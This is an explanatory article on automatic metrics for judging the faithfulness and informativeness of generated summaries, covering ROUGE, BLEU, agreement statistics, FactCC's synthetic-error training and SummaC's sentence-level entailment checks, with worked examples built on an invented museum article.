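# Measuring the faithfulness and informativeness of generated summaries and table descriptions: FactCC, QuestEval, PARENT and what each captures

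## What faithfulness and informativeness mean, and how a metric is checked against people

Automatic summarisation is the task of producing a short text that keeps the important content of a longer one. In a related task, data-to-text generation, a program turns a table or a set of database records into sentences. Language models do both fluently, but in both tasks they sometimes state things the input does not support or leave out what a reader most needs. People can spot either fault, but slowly. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of one research competition would take over 3,000 hours. Researchers therefore rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that score an output. Using such a score requires knowing which of the two faults lowers it and how often it matches a careful reader's judgement.

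The source is the article being summarized or the table being described, and the output must be true to it. A reference is a text that somebody wrote or collected in advance as an example of a good output.

### One article, four summaries

Here is an invented article of two sentences:

> The clock museum in Lisbon will close in May for roof repairs, its director, Ana Reis, said on Monday. The architect Tomás Leal will lead the work, and the museum will reopen in October.

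Most readers would probably pick out four essential points: the museum closes in May, it reopens in October, the reason is the roof, and Leal leads the work. We assume the article is accurate and consider four summaries, each named after a word it contains.

| Name | Summary | Faithful to the article? | True of the world? | Essential points covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leal | The clock museum in Lisbon will close from May to October for roof repairs led by Tomás Leal. | yes | yes | 4 of 4 |
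| Monday | The director of a museum in Lisbon spoke on Monday. | yes | yes | 0 of 4 |
| Reis | The clock museum in Lisbon will close from May to October for roof repairs led by Ana Reis. | no | no | 3 of 4 |
| Portugal | The clock museum in Lisbon, the capital of Portugal, will close from May to October for roof repairs. | no | yes | 3 of 4 |

An output is faithful when it states only what the source supports, factual when it is true of the world, and informative when it conveys the important content of the source. The Monday summary is faithful and factual but gives the reader almost no information. The Portugal summary is factual but not faithful, because the article doesn't support the remark about the capital. A summary can also be faithful without being factual. If Leal left the project the day after publication, the Leal summary would still match the article but would no longer be true.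 Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, make this distinction between fact checking, which tests a claim against all available knowledge, and consistency checking, which tests it against one document that may itself be wrong.

Papers use different terms for faithfulness, and many call it "factual consistency". Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, use "factuality" but judge it against the source article. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve metrics on eleven annotated datasets, uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms. It is safer to check what the annotators compared the output with than to rely on the name of the score.

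*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides unfaithful content into two kinds by origin. An intrinsic error misuses material from the source, as when the Reis summary attaches a name from the article to the wrong job. An extrinsic error adds material that is not in the source, such as "the capital of Portugal". These labels don't indicate whether the content is true. A summary saying that the museum closed in June would contradict the article, but the error would still be extrinsic because the article never mentions June. The paper also classes the invented first name "Nigel", for the politician Zac Goldsmith, as extrinsic.

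Both kinds of error were common in the systems of that time. For each of 500 BBC articles, three annotators marked the unsupported words in five one-sentence summaries, four from different systems and one from the journalist. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained an error that all three annotators had marked. So did 77% of the journalists' summaries, mostly because journalists add background. By contrast, over 90% of the systems' extrinsic errors were also false.

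Researchers disagree about whether the Portugal summary is at fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept an addition that is true and improves the summary, and they point out that a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. *TRUE* counts any addition the source doesn't support as an error, because judging truth about the world depends on what the judge knows and believes, while support in a given text is better defined. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) adopt the same strict rule in *SummaC* for a practical reason, which is that unsupported additions are mostly false, so a checker loses little by flagging them all. That argument gets weaker as models know more. In the 2020 data, 6.6% of the extrinsic errors of a system built on a pretrained model were true, against 2.2% for one without pretraining. The strict rule has the better case as a definition for a metric,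 because two people can apply it using only the article, but users who welcome true background should expect a strict metric to penalise it.

Informativeness is harder to define, because someone has to decide what matters. The rating guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) define key information as the points that a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential. Raters score coverage on a scale where 1 means the summary misses most of those points and 3 means it has the most important ones but lacks several secondary details. They score faithfulness separately. Both qualities can instead be measured by counting. *DUALVIEW* (2026) gives the definitions for the summary benchmark MSumBench, where completeness is the fraction of the source's key facts that at least one summary sentence covers, and faithfulness is the fraction of summary sentences without a factual error.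 By these definitions, the Monday summary scores 0 for completeness and 1 for faithfulness.

### What a metric can compare

A metric can compare an output with a reference, the source, or both. Comparison with a reference suits informativeness, since the person who wrote the reference has already decided what mattered. It is a poor test of faithfulness, because it ignores the source and the reference may itself be unfaithful to the source, as the BBC sentences were. Table descriptions have the same problem, so PARENT uses the table as well as the reference to handle divergent references, which contain information missing from the table.

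A metric that compares the output with its source needs no reference answer, so it can be used on any new text. It can test faithfulness by checking each part of the output against the source, or informativeness by checking whether the output includes each important point of the source.

The oldest metrics still in wide use, ROUGE and BLEU, compare with a reference by counting n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words. Lin's ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output:

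$$\text{ROUGE-}N=\frac{\text{number of n-grams in the reference that the output matches}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference}}$$

BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, designed for machine translation, divides by the number of n-grams in the output instead. It caps the credit for repetition, so that "the the the the the the the" earns 2/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". It then takes the geometric mean of the precisions $p_n$ for runs of one to four words and multiplies by a brevity penalty $BP$, without which a two-word output such as "of the" could score perfectly on single words and pairs:

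$$\text{BLEU}=BP\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac14\log p_n\right),\qquad BP=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the outputs and $r$ the length of the closest references, both over the whole test set.

With the Leal summary as the reference, the Reis summary shares 16 of 18 words and 15 of 17 word pairs, so it scores 0.89 on ROUGE-1 and 0.88 on both ROUGE-2 and BLEU. Its one error lowers each score by only about a tenth, although it names the wrong person as in charge of the work. A faithful paraphrase, "Repairs to the roof mean visitors cannot enter the clock museum between May and October", matches 8 of the 18 words and 2 of the 17 pairs, so it scores only 0.44 on ROUGE-1 and 0.12 on ROUGE-2. This happens because every n-gram counts equally, as Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) note in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination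 assessment in Large Language Models*, although a few of them carry most of the meaning. Lin's own example shows the effect on four words. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, since each shares only the pair "the gunman". ROUGE-L, a variant that counts the longest sequence of words in the same order, gives these two 0.75 and 0.5, but it still gives the Reis summary 0.89.

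### Precision, recall and entailment

ROUGE-N as Lin defined it is a recall, and BLEU combines several precisions. The two terms apply to any unit one can count. Applied to claims, precision is the share of the output's claims that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's important points that the output contains. So precision follows faithfulness and recall follows informativeness. The F-score combines them as a harmonic mean:

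$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. The Monday summary has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, so its F-score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. But summaries of different quality can get the same F-score. The Reis summary and the Portugal summary each make four claims, three of which the article supports, and each covers three of the four essential points. Both score 0.75, though only one would mislead a reader. ROUGE figures are also comparable only if they are the same kind of score. Lin's formula for ROUGE-N is a recall, but *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) describes ROUGE-N as an F-score.

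Counting supported claims requires a test for support. Word overlap is a poor test, so metrics usually use entailment instead. A text entails a claim if a person who read the text would conclude that the claim is true. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying the relation between a premise and a hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. With the museum article as the premise, the Leal and Monday summaries are entailed, and the Reis summary is contradicted. The Portugal summary is neutral because the article doesn't establish what the capital of Portugal is. Faithfulness requires entailment, so a faithfulness checker counts both neutral and contradicted claims as unfaithful.

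### Checking a metric against people

To validate a metric, researchers collect real outputs, have people judge them, and measure how well the scores agree with the judgements. The human side needs checking before the metric does. Two annotators can agree often by luck alone when most outputs deserve the same label, and kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two annotators who each labeled a random 85% of sentences faithful would agree on 74.5% of the sentences on average. If two annotators who read the sentences also each label 85% faithful, and they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.61. Cohen's kappa is used for two annotators and Fleiss's kappa for more than two.

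In the FRANK annotation by Pagnoni and colleagues, three crowd workers judged each of 4,942 summary sentences as factual or not and sorted the errors into seven types. On average 91% of the workers sided with the majority, but with three people and two labels that figure cannot fall below 67%, and kappa was 0.58. The majority label was more reliable than any one worker's, with a kappa of 0.86 against an expert on 201 sentences. Kryściński and colleagues gave up on crowdsourcing because agreement was too low, labelled their test sentences themselves, and cited earlier work in which kappa reached 0.75 only with twelve annotations per item. Laban and colleagues calculated kappa for the four datasets in their benchmark that had several annotators per summary and got values from 0.53 to 0.80. A small difference between two metrics means little when agreement on the labels is at the lower end of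 that range.

**When the judgement is yes or no.** The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of outputs on which metric and people agree, and it misleads badly when one label dominates. The test data for FactCC, the classifier that Kryściński and colleagues built to flag unsupported summary sentences, contains 503 items, of which 85.0% are faithful by Laban and colleagues' count. A program that passed every sentence unread would be 85% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful outputs that the metric passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags:

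$$\text{BAcc}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{faithful and passed}}{\text{all faithful}}+\frac{\text{unfaithful and flagged}}{\text{all unfaithful}}\right)$$

The program that passes everything gets 100% on the faithful sentences and 0% on the unfaithful ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. On 200 sentences with the same mix, 170 faithful and 30 not, a real checker might pass 136 of the faithful ones (80%) and flag 21 of the unfaithful ones (70%). Its plain accuracy would be 78.5%, below the 85% of the program that passes everything, but its balanced accuracy would be 75%. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of faithful summaries ranges from about 7% to 91% across the six datasets they combined.

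Balanced accuracy doesn't show how many of a checker's flags are false alarms. In the example, 34 of the checker's 55 flags are on faithful sentences, so an editor who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong in more than half of them. Precision and recall now measure how well the checker catches errors. Its recall is 21 of 30, or 70%, and its precision is 21 of 55, or 38%. Metrics with similar balanced accuracy can also differ a great deal in its two halves, the share of supported claims passed and the share of unsupported claims caught. *Verify with Caution* (2025) reports balanced accuracies of 77.7% for the checker Bespoke-7B and 80% for the language model GPT-4-turbo on one dataset, but the gap between the two shares was 26 points for Bespoke-7B and 11 for GPT-4-turbo. On another dataset their totals were equal and the two shares were swapped. Someone who screens medical summaries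 and someone who filters training data would want different shares to be high.

Most metrics return a score between 0 and 1, so turning it into a yes or no requires a threshold, and a threshold that suits one dataset may fail on another. Laban and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset on held-out data. *TRUE* avoids the choice by reporting the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which covers all thresholds at once. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful output scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing again gives 0.5. It is useful for comparing metrics, but anyone using a metric to accept or reject outputs must still pick a threshold.

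If people rate outputs on a scale, such as 1 to 5, a metric is judged by how well its scores correlate with their ratings, rather than by its accuracy. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line. Spearman's is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only whether the order matches. Both run from −1 to 1. If people give four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a metric gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, Spearman's coefficient is exactly 1 and Pearson's is 0.90. Kendall's coefficient compares the number of pairs of outputs that people and the metric put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Maynez and colleagues used Spearman's coefficient to test metrics against their annotators' faithfulness judgements. It was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, which they label very weak, and 0.431 for an entailment classifier, which they label moderate.

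### Ranking systems and judging single outputs

A correlation also depends on what one correlates. For a system-level figure, researchers average the metric's scores for each system, average the human scores for each system, and correlate the two lists of averages. With $N$ systems and $M$ inputs, and with $x_i^j$ and $z_i^j$ as the metric's and the people's scores for system $i$ on input $j$, Deutsch and colleagues write it as

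$$r_{\text{SYS}}=\text{CORR}\left(\left\{\left(\frac1M\sum_{j}x_i^j,\ \frac1M\sum_{j}z_i^j\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

An instance-level correlation, which many papers call summary-level, uses the scores of individual outputs. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) describes a version that correlates metric and human scores across different systems' summaries of the same input, then averages the correlations over inputs. Other studies pool all outputs and calculate a single correlation, which can give a different number.

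A metric can agree with people about how faithful each system is overall and still misjudge most of the individual summaries. Suppose two systems each summarise the same four articles. People find system A faithful on articles 1 and 2, and system B on articles 1, 2 and 3. The metric labels as faithful A's summaries of articles 3 and 4, and B's of articles 2, 3 and 4. Both people and the metric rate A faithful half the time and B three quarters of the time, but the metric is wrong about six of the eight summaries.

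Errors of this kind cancel out in an average, and the designers of the early metrics relied on this. Papineni and colleagues state in a footnote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only over a whole test corpus. In their example, a system writes "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia". It loses points unfairly on that sentence, but all systems lose points in that way now and then. Lin also tested ROUGE on system averages, comparing its scores with human scores for how much of a manual summary's content each output covered. The original evidence for ROUGE is therefore about the informativeness of whole systems, and it doesn't show whether ROUGE can detect a false name in a single summary.

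Later work confirms the gap between instance-level and system-level correlation. In *References Matter* (2025), reference-based metrics had little or no instance-level correlation with human judgments on two datasets, and the correlation was lower for summaries from large language models than for those from older systems. System-level correlations were generally higher on the older data. But in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023), the system rankings from commonly used metrics were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the human rankings.

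A high system-level correlation may come from easy comparisons. The standard datasets mix strong and weak systems, which almost any metric can tell apart, but a researcher typically wants to know whether a new system beats a slightly older one. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found an average reported gain of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on a common news dataset. They then recalculated the correlation using only pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other, and it was near zero. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on few systems and few judged summaries. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, a dataset with 16 systems and 100 judged summaries from each, the 95% confidence interval for the standard system-level correlation ran from −0.09 to 0.84.

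A published correlation means little without its level, coefficient and data. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, tabulated how a dozen or so well-known metrics were first validated. Tasks, datasets, coefficients and levels all differed, so the reported figures cannot be used to rank the metrics. Faithfulness metrics are usually meant to catch a bad output before someone reads it, so the instance-level correlation is the relevant one. *TRUE* makes the same point in criticising earlier studies, which had mostly reported system-level correlations.

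Even with the right level and the right statistic, the human labels can be a problem. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but most benchmarks hold a single human label per summary, and annotators may not have applied the rule. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested this with five language models that judged every sentence separately. It combined each model's verdicts by taking either the minimum, which is the strict rule, or the mean, so a three-sentence summary with one error gets 0 or 0.67. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models; on the other two, this held for three of the five. The researchers also reread sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had passed, and found that 61 of 78 were unsupported. The sample is small and the models make mistakes,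 but a metric that gives a high score to a summary with one bad sentence in five can agree with such labels better than a metric that gives it a low score.

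## FactCC: a classifier trained on deliberately corrupted sentences

Careful human labels for faithfulness are slow and expensive to collect, and in 2019 nobody had enough of them to train a classifier. Kryściński and colleagues instead took sentences from news articles, corrupted some of them by fixed rules, and trained FactCC to tell the corrupted sentences from the unaltered ones. This is a form of weak supervision, in which automatic rules supply the labels and nobody checks them one by one.

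The researchers based the rules on errors they found in the output of the summarisation systems of the time. Most were wrong names, numbers and pronouns, while false negations and common-sense errors were rarer. FactCC compares each summary sentence with the whole article rather than with one article sentence at a time, because a summary sentence may draw on several parts of an article, and "she" in one article sentence may refer to a person named in another.

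### Making a million examples

The articles come from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories that researchers often use to train summarisation systems. For each article, a program picks one sentence at random and treats it as a claim about the article. The claim is faithful, because it is a copy. The program then rewrites it, sometimes in ways that keep the meaning and sometimes in ways that change it. Suppose the article about the clock museum had a third sentence, "Reis said her staff will move the clocks to Porto in April." The rules could turn it into these examples:

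| Transformation | Resulting claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reis said her staff will move the clocks to Porto in April. | consistent |
| Paraphrase | According to Reis, her employees will transfer the clocks to Porto in April. | consistent |
| Entity swap | Reis said her staff will move the clocks to Lisbon in April. | inconsistent |
| Number swap | Reis said her staff will move the clocks to Porto in October. | inconsistent |
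| Pronoun swap | Reis said your staff will move the clocks to Porto in April. | inconsistent |
| Negation | Reis said her staff will not move the clocks to Porto in April. | inconsistent |
| Noise | Reis said her staff will will move the clocks to Porto in April. | same as before the noise |

The paraphrases come from back-translation. Google's translation service translates the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and then back into English, which usually changes some words but keeps the meaning. The program also corrupts paraphrased sentences, so a reworded claim can have either label.

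For the entity and number swaps, a named-entity recogniser finds names, dates and figures in both the claim and the article. It sorts them into two groups, one for people, places and institutions and one for dates and other numbers. The program replaces an item in the claim with a random item from the same group in the article, without checking whether the result makes sense. Because people, places and institutions share a group, one published example turns the football coach Guy Luzon into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The pronoun swap is a little stricter and replaces a possessive only with another possessive. Negation adds "not" after an auxiliary verb such as "will", or deletes an existing "not".

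FactCC's training data includes noise that imitates the repeated and missing words in neural summarisers' output. Each word has a small preset chance of being doubled or dropped, whatever the claim's label, so doubled words don't help the classifier predict faithfulness.

This procedure yielded 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them inconsistent. The classifier is BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of general text. It takes in the article and the claim together, and one added layer uses its internal representation of the pair to classify the claim as consistent or inconsistent. The researchers trained it for ten passes over the synthetic examples and published the version that did best on 931 real summary sentences they had labelled by hand.

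A second version, FactCCX, also locates the error. The program that makes the training examples records which article sentence it sampled and which words it changed, and FactCCX learns to predict both. For the entity swap above, it should pick out the article's third sentence and the word "Lisbon". In a real case, a summariser wrote that Angela Moore was at home with "his grandchildren". FactCCX correctly flagged the sentence. Moore was a publicist, and the man at home was the musician B.B. King.

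### How well it did

The main test used the 503 hand-labelled sentences described earlier, which come from ten summarisation systems. For comparison, the researchers trained the same BERT model on MNLI, a large NLI dataset, and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on MNLI | 51.51% | 0.09 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 52.07% | 0.09 |
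| FactCC | 74.15% | 0.51 |
| FactCCX | 72.88% | 0.50 |

An F1 as low as 0.51 is consistent with this balanced accuracy only if the F1 measures how well the classifier finds unfaithful sentences. The two figures then imply that FactCC caught roughly 60% of the errors and that somewhat more than half of its flags were false alarms. The same calculation implies that the two comparison models passed nearly every sentence and caught about one error in twenty.

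The comparison slightly disadvantaged the models trained on MNLI and FEVER. The researchers removed all neutral examples from both datasets before training, so these models learned to recognise contradictions but never saw a claim that simply lacked support. They were also trained on premises of about a sentence but tested on whole articles. FactCC's lead is smaller on shorter inputs. In a test from an earlier study, each item pairs one article sentence with a correct claim and an incorrect one, and models are measured by how often they score the incorrect claim higher. Guessing gives 50%. BERT trained on NLI data was wrong 35.9% of the time, the best earlier model 32.4% and FactCC 30.0%. Since FactCC leads by only 2.4 points here, much of its large advantage on whole articles probably comes from having trained on them.

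Crowd workers evaluated FactCCX's highlights on 100 sentences from the test set, half of them faithful, with three workers per sentence. They rated the highlights in the article at least somewhat helpful in 92% of their answers, and the highlights in the claim in 81%. Other workers marked the relevant passages themselves without seeing the highlights, and about 65% of the model's highlights lay entirely inside the passages they marked.

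Highlights also cut the average time per item from 225 to 178 seconds, or 21%, and raised Fleiss's kappa from 0.157 to 0.253. Kryściński and colleagues report the rise in kappa as 38%, but it is about 61%. Dividing the gain by the new kappa instead of the old one gives 38%. Agreement was poor with or without highlights. The gain may also overstate the benefit, because workers who see the same highlights can agree by following them, even when the highlights are wrong. Speed and agreement don't show whether the workers' verdicts were more often correct.

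### What the recipe leaves out

The researchers found that most of the sentences FactCC misclassified contained commonsense errors, which people spot immediately but simple rules cannot generate. FactCC also checks each summary sentence separately, so it cannot detect errors that depend on how sentences relate. If the first sentence of a summary is about Reis and the second begins "He", the second may match the article on its own but be wrong when "He" refers to Reis. FactCC also cannot detect when two summary sentences put events in the wrong order.

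FactCC's training data also lacks faithful claims that combine two sentences or condense a paragraph, because every consistent example is an article sentence, either copied or back-translated. The Leal summary combines two sentences, taking the closure from the article's first sentence and the architect from the second. FactCC might pass this summary, but its training data contains nothing similar, so copying a sentence from the article is the safest way to get a good score.

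*TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the text in such training sets is copied from the source articles. In FactCC's examples, 93% of the words were in runs shared with the article, averaging about eight words each. In summaries written by models, the runs were between two and three words long. *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that in later tests FactCC worked well mainly on easy cases, where the summaries that copy heavily are faithful and the reworded ones are not. A classifier can do well on such data by measuring copying.

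The inconsistent examples are narrow too. Swapped-in names and numbers always come from the same article, and no rule invents material, so these errors are all intrinsic. The Reis summary, which gives an architect's job to the museum's director, looks like a typical training error, but the Portugal summary does not look like any of them. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, argued that this approach limits performance because it is hard to write rules for every kind of error a summariser can make.

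### Do synthetic errors resemble real ones?

Goyal and Durrett (2021) checked this in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* by manually categorizing errors in synthetic data, including data made with FactCC's rules, and in summaries from systems trained on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. XSum, the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues had studied, has heavily reworded summaries.

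The two collections differed from each other as well as from the synthetic data. In the XSum summaries, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. Only 14% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries contained an error, and most of those errors arose when a system shortened or merged sentences. One summary said two boys were "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's rules produce some errors about who did what, but almost all of these are pronoun swaps.

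Goyal and Durrett then trained a classifier of the same general design on FactCC-style data, with separate training sets for CNN/DailyMail and XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, it reached 96.4% balanced accuracy on held-out synthetic examples and 72.3% on the real sentences in FactCC's test set. On XSum, it reached 96.1% on synthetic examples but only 50.9% on real summaries, about the same as guessing. Bad labels may explain part of this drop. The method labels uncorrupted reference summaries as consistent, but Maynez and colleagues found that most of XSum's references are unfaithful.

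Real errors from XSum summaries were better training data than synthetic errors for classifiers tested on XSum, but worse for classifiers tested on CNN/DailyMail. A classifier trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries reached 65.6% on XSum. Another reached 78.7%. It judged each grammatical link between two words, so it could use the annotators' word-by-word marks. But the best classifier trained on XSum labels scored 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, below every classifier trained on synthetic CNN/DailyMail errors. Classifiers seem to learn the errors found in one kind of summary, whether a rule or a summariser made them.

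*TrueTeacher* provides the fairest comparison of recipes, because Gekhman and colleagues gave each one 100,000 examples made from CNN/DailyMail articles. They tested the resulting classifiers on human-labelled summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The starting point was ANLI, an NLI dataset that people wrote to fool existing models. *Falsesum* makes false summaries with a language model that Utama and colleagues trained to fill gaps in reference summaries. At generation time they withhold the right phrases, so that "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" becomes "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". A control word tells the model whether to misuse the article's content or to invent something. In the *TrueTeacher* recipe, five summarisers of different sizes summarise the articles without deliberate corruption, and a very large language model labels each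 summary consistent or not. It labelled 68% of the smallest summariser's summaries inconsistent, against 14% of the largest's. The smallest summariser supplies about 40% of all the inconsistent summaries, the largest share of the five.

These are the ROC AUC scores, multiplied by 100, for an 11-billion-parameter classifier:

| Training data | Tested on CNN/DailyMail summaries | Tested on XSum summaries |
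|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC only | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| FactCC and ANLI | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| *Falsesum* and ANLI | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| *TrueTeacher* and ANLI | 87.9 | 86.0 |

Adding FactCC's examples to ANLI's training data raises scores by about three points on the kind of news summary they imitate but lowers them by almost four on XSum. *Falsesum* generates subtler errors and shows the same pattern more strongly, so subtler errors alone don't solve the problem.

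Gekhman and colleagues also tested two explanations for this separately. A corruption may fail to create an error, which makes the label wrong, or the corrupted text may look unlike a real summary. When the large model relabelled *Falsesum*'s examples, the average score on the summaries in the *TRUE* benchmark rose from 80.8 to 85.3. When they used real summaries but made the labels about as unreliable as *Falsesum*'s, the score was 85.5. Real summaries with good labels gave 86.4, so improving either the labels or the text recovered most of the loss. It can also be hard to tell whether a corruption created an error. Gekhman and colleagues say FactCC's rules created one by changing "firetruck" to "fire engine", which many readers would call a paraphrase.

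### Where training data comes from now

Once large language models could label text, many researchers stopped training on deliberately corrupted sentences. *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) collects real outputs from summarisation and dialogue systems and labels them with three existing metrics. Each metric labels only the outputs it scores with confidence. A statistical model then estimates each metric's reliability from the pattern of agreement among them and combines their labels into a probability that the output is faithful. Using real outputs removes the mismatch between the training text and what systems actually write, but the new classifier may miss any kind of error that all three metrics miss.

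*MiniCheck* (2024) hides the traces of corruption by changing the evidence instead of the claim. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the claim that a museum will be shut in July, one sentence might say that it closes in May and the other that it reopens in October. GPT-4 then writes one document containing both sentences, which supports the claim, and another that leaves one out, which usually doesn't. A second check discards the documents that still support the claim despite the omission. Because the same claim appears under both labels, a classifier cannot guess the answer from odd phrasing, as it might with "Charlton coach Bordeaux". After training on 14,000 such examples, a checker that had already trained on 4.7 million improved its balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7%, averaged over ten human-labelled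 datasets with no injected errors.

Training methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly try to make the examples harder or the labels cleaner. *FactCG* (2025) generates claims that need several steps of reasoning by building a graph of a document's contents and turning a connected, multi-step piece of it into a claim. In *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a large reasoning model judges existing document–claim pairs and explains each verdict. The method discards an example if the verdict contradicts the dataset's label, or if the explanation doesn't make a smaller model more confident of the right answer. The smaller model trains on the remaining examples, then reinforcement learning rewards it for correct verdicts and for explanations that lead an untrained model to the correct verdict. These explanations serve a similar purpose to FactCCX's highlights, but *FaithLens* also tests whether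 they help.

Researchers still use injected errors, especially in fields with no labelled data. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) covers a benchmark built by inserting errors into software bug reports, rewriting the reports as running text and filtering out poor results with a score based on PARENT. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, survey the datasets for testing error detectors and distinguish natural errors from two artificial kinds: those that researchers provoke, for instance by withholding the text a model needs to answer a question, and those that researchers insert. They warn that success on inserted errors may not carry over to natural ones, because inserted errors may contain traces of how they were made.

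The best recent evidence that a detector trained on artificial errors can catch real ones comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews. A language model inserted the training errors, following a list of error types. The detector then caught all 20 of the errors that the researchers had found in 1,161 real reviews. Its accuracy stayed within a few points on errors inserted by two other language models, so it had not simply learned patterns in one model's errors. This is much better transfer than FactCC's rules achieved on XSum, but 20 cases are few, and a detector that misses one error in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time. The detector also had a false-positive rate of 22.1%, flagging about 250 of the 1,141 reviews without a known error, so an editor who checked every flag would find roughly one real error in every fourteen.

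## Entailment checks sentence by sentence, and the checkers trained since

NLI models could judge whether one sentence follows from another well before FactCC existed. The obvious plan was to apply them to summaries without any further training. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tried this on CNN/DailyMail articles. A summariser considers many candidate summaries and normally outputs the one it rates most probable. Falke and colleagues scored the candidates for entailment and picked the one with the highest score instead. For a summary $S$ with sentences $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and an article $D$, the score is

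$$\sigma(S)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d\in D}N(d,s_j)$$

where $N(d,s)$ is the NLI model's probability that article sentence $d$ entails summary sentence $s$. Each summary sentence gets the score of the article sentence that best supports it, and the summary gets the average.

The researchers first tried five NLI models on 107 articles, each with five candidate summaries, some correct and some wrong. The summariser's own first choice was wrong for 42.1% of these articles. Reranking with the weakest NLI model raised that to 51.4%, slightly worse than choosing at random, while reranking with BERT cut it to 28.0%. The final test used 100 new articles and an older model, ESIM, because the BERT version wasn't ready. Reranking with ESIM raised the share of wrong summaries from 26% to 29%, replacing 11 wrong summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with wrong ones. That difference could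 easily be chance, so the test is better evidence that ESIM didn't help than that it did harm.

People could easily see the models' mistakes. One article reported that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after he died. A candidate summary stated that "the home was built for inspection", and all five models gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%. Falke and colleagues suggest that the models made such mistakes because they had been trained on text other than news and because NLI models tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

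### The SummaC matrix

Laban and colleagues blamed the length of the input for the poor results of the NLI models in the FactCC comparison, where the models read whole articles. In the example that opens the SummaC paper, an NLI model reads a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary in one go and returns an entailment probability of 0.91, although nothing in the article supports the last summary sentence. SummaC runs the model on each of the twelve sentence pairs instead:

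| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

SummaC-ZS, the simple version of the method, averages the bottom row and gets 0.67. Without the third summary sentence, the score would be 0.985. The matrix also shows which sentence lowers the score. A bad sentence is easier to miss in the average of a longer summary, though. For example, nine sentences at 0.985 and one at 0.04 give 0.89.

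Falke and colleagues had used the same formula. Their models also took one article sentence at a time, so input length cannot explain why their reranking failed. The NLI models had improved in the meantime. In SummaC-ZS, the weakest of the five 2019 models reached an average balanced accuracy of 56.9% over Laban and colleagues' six datasets. A BERT-sized model trained on MNLI reached 69.5%, and a larger one trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset, reached 72.1%.

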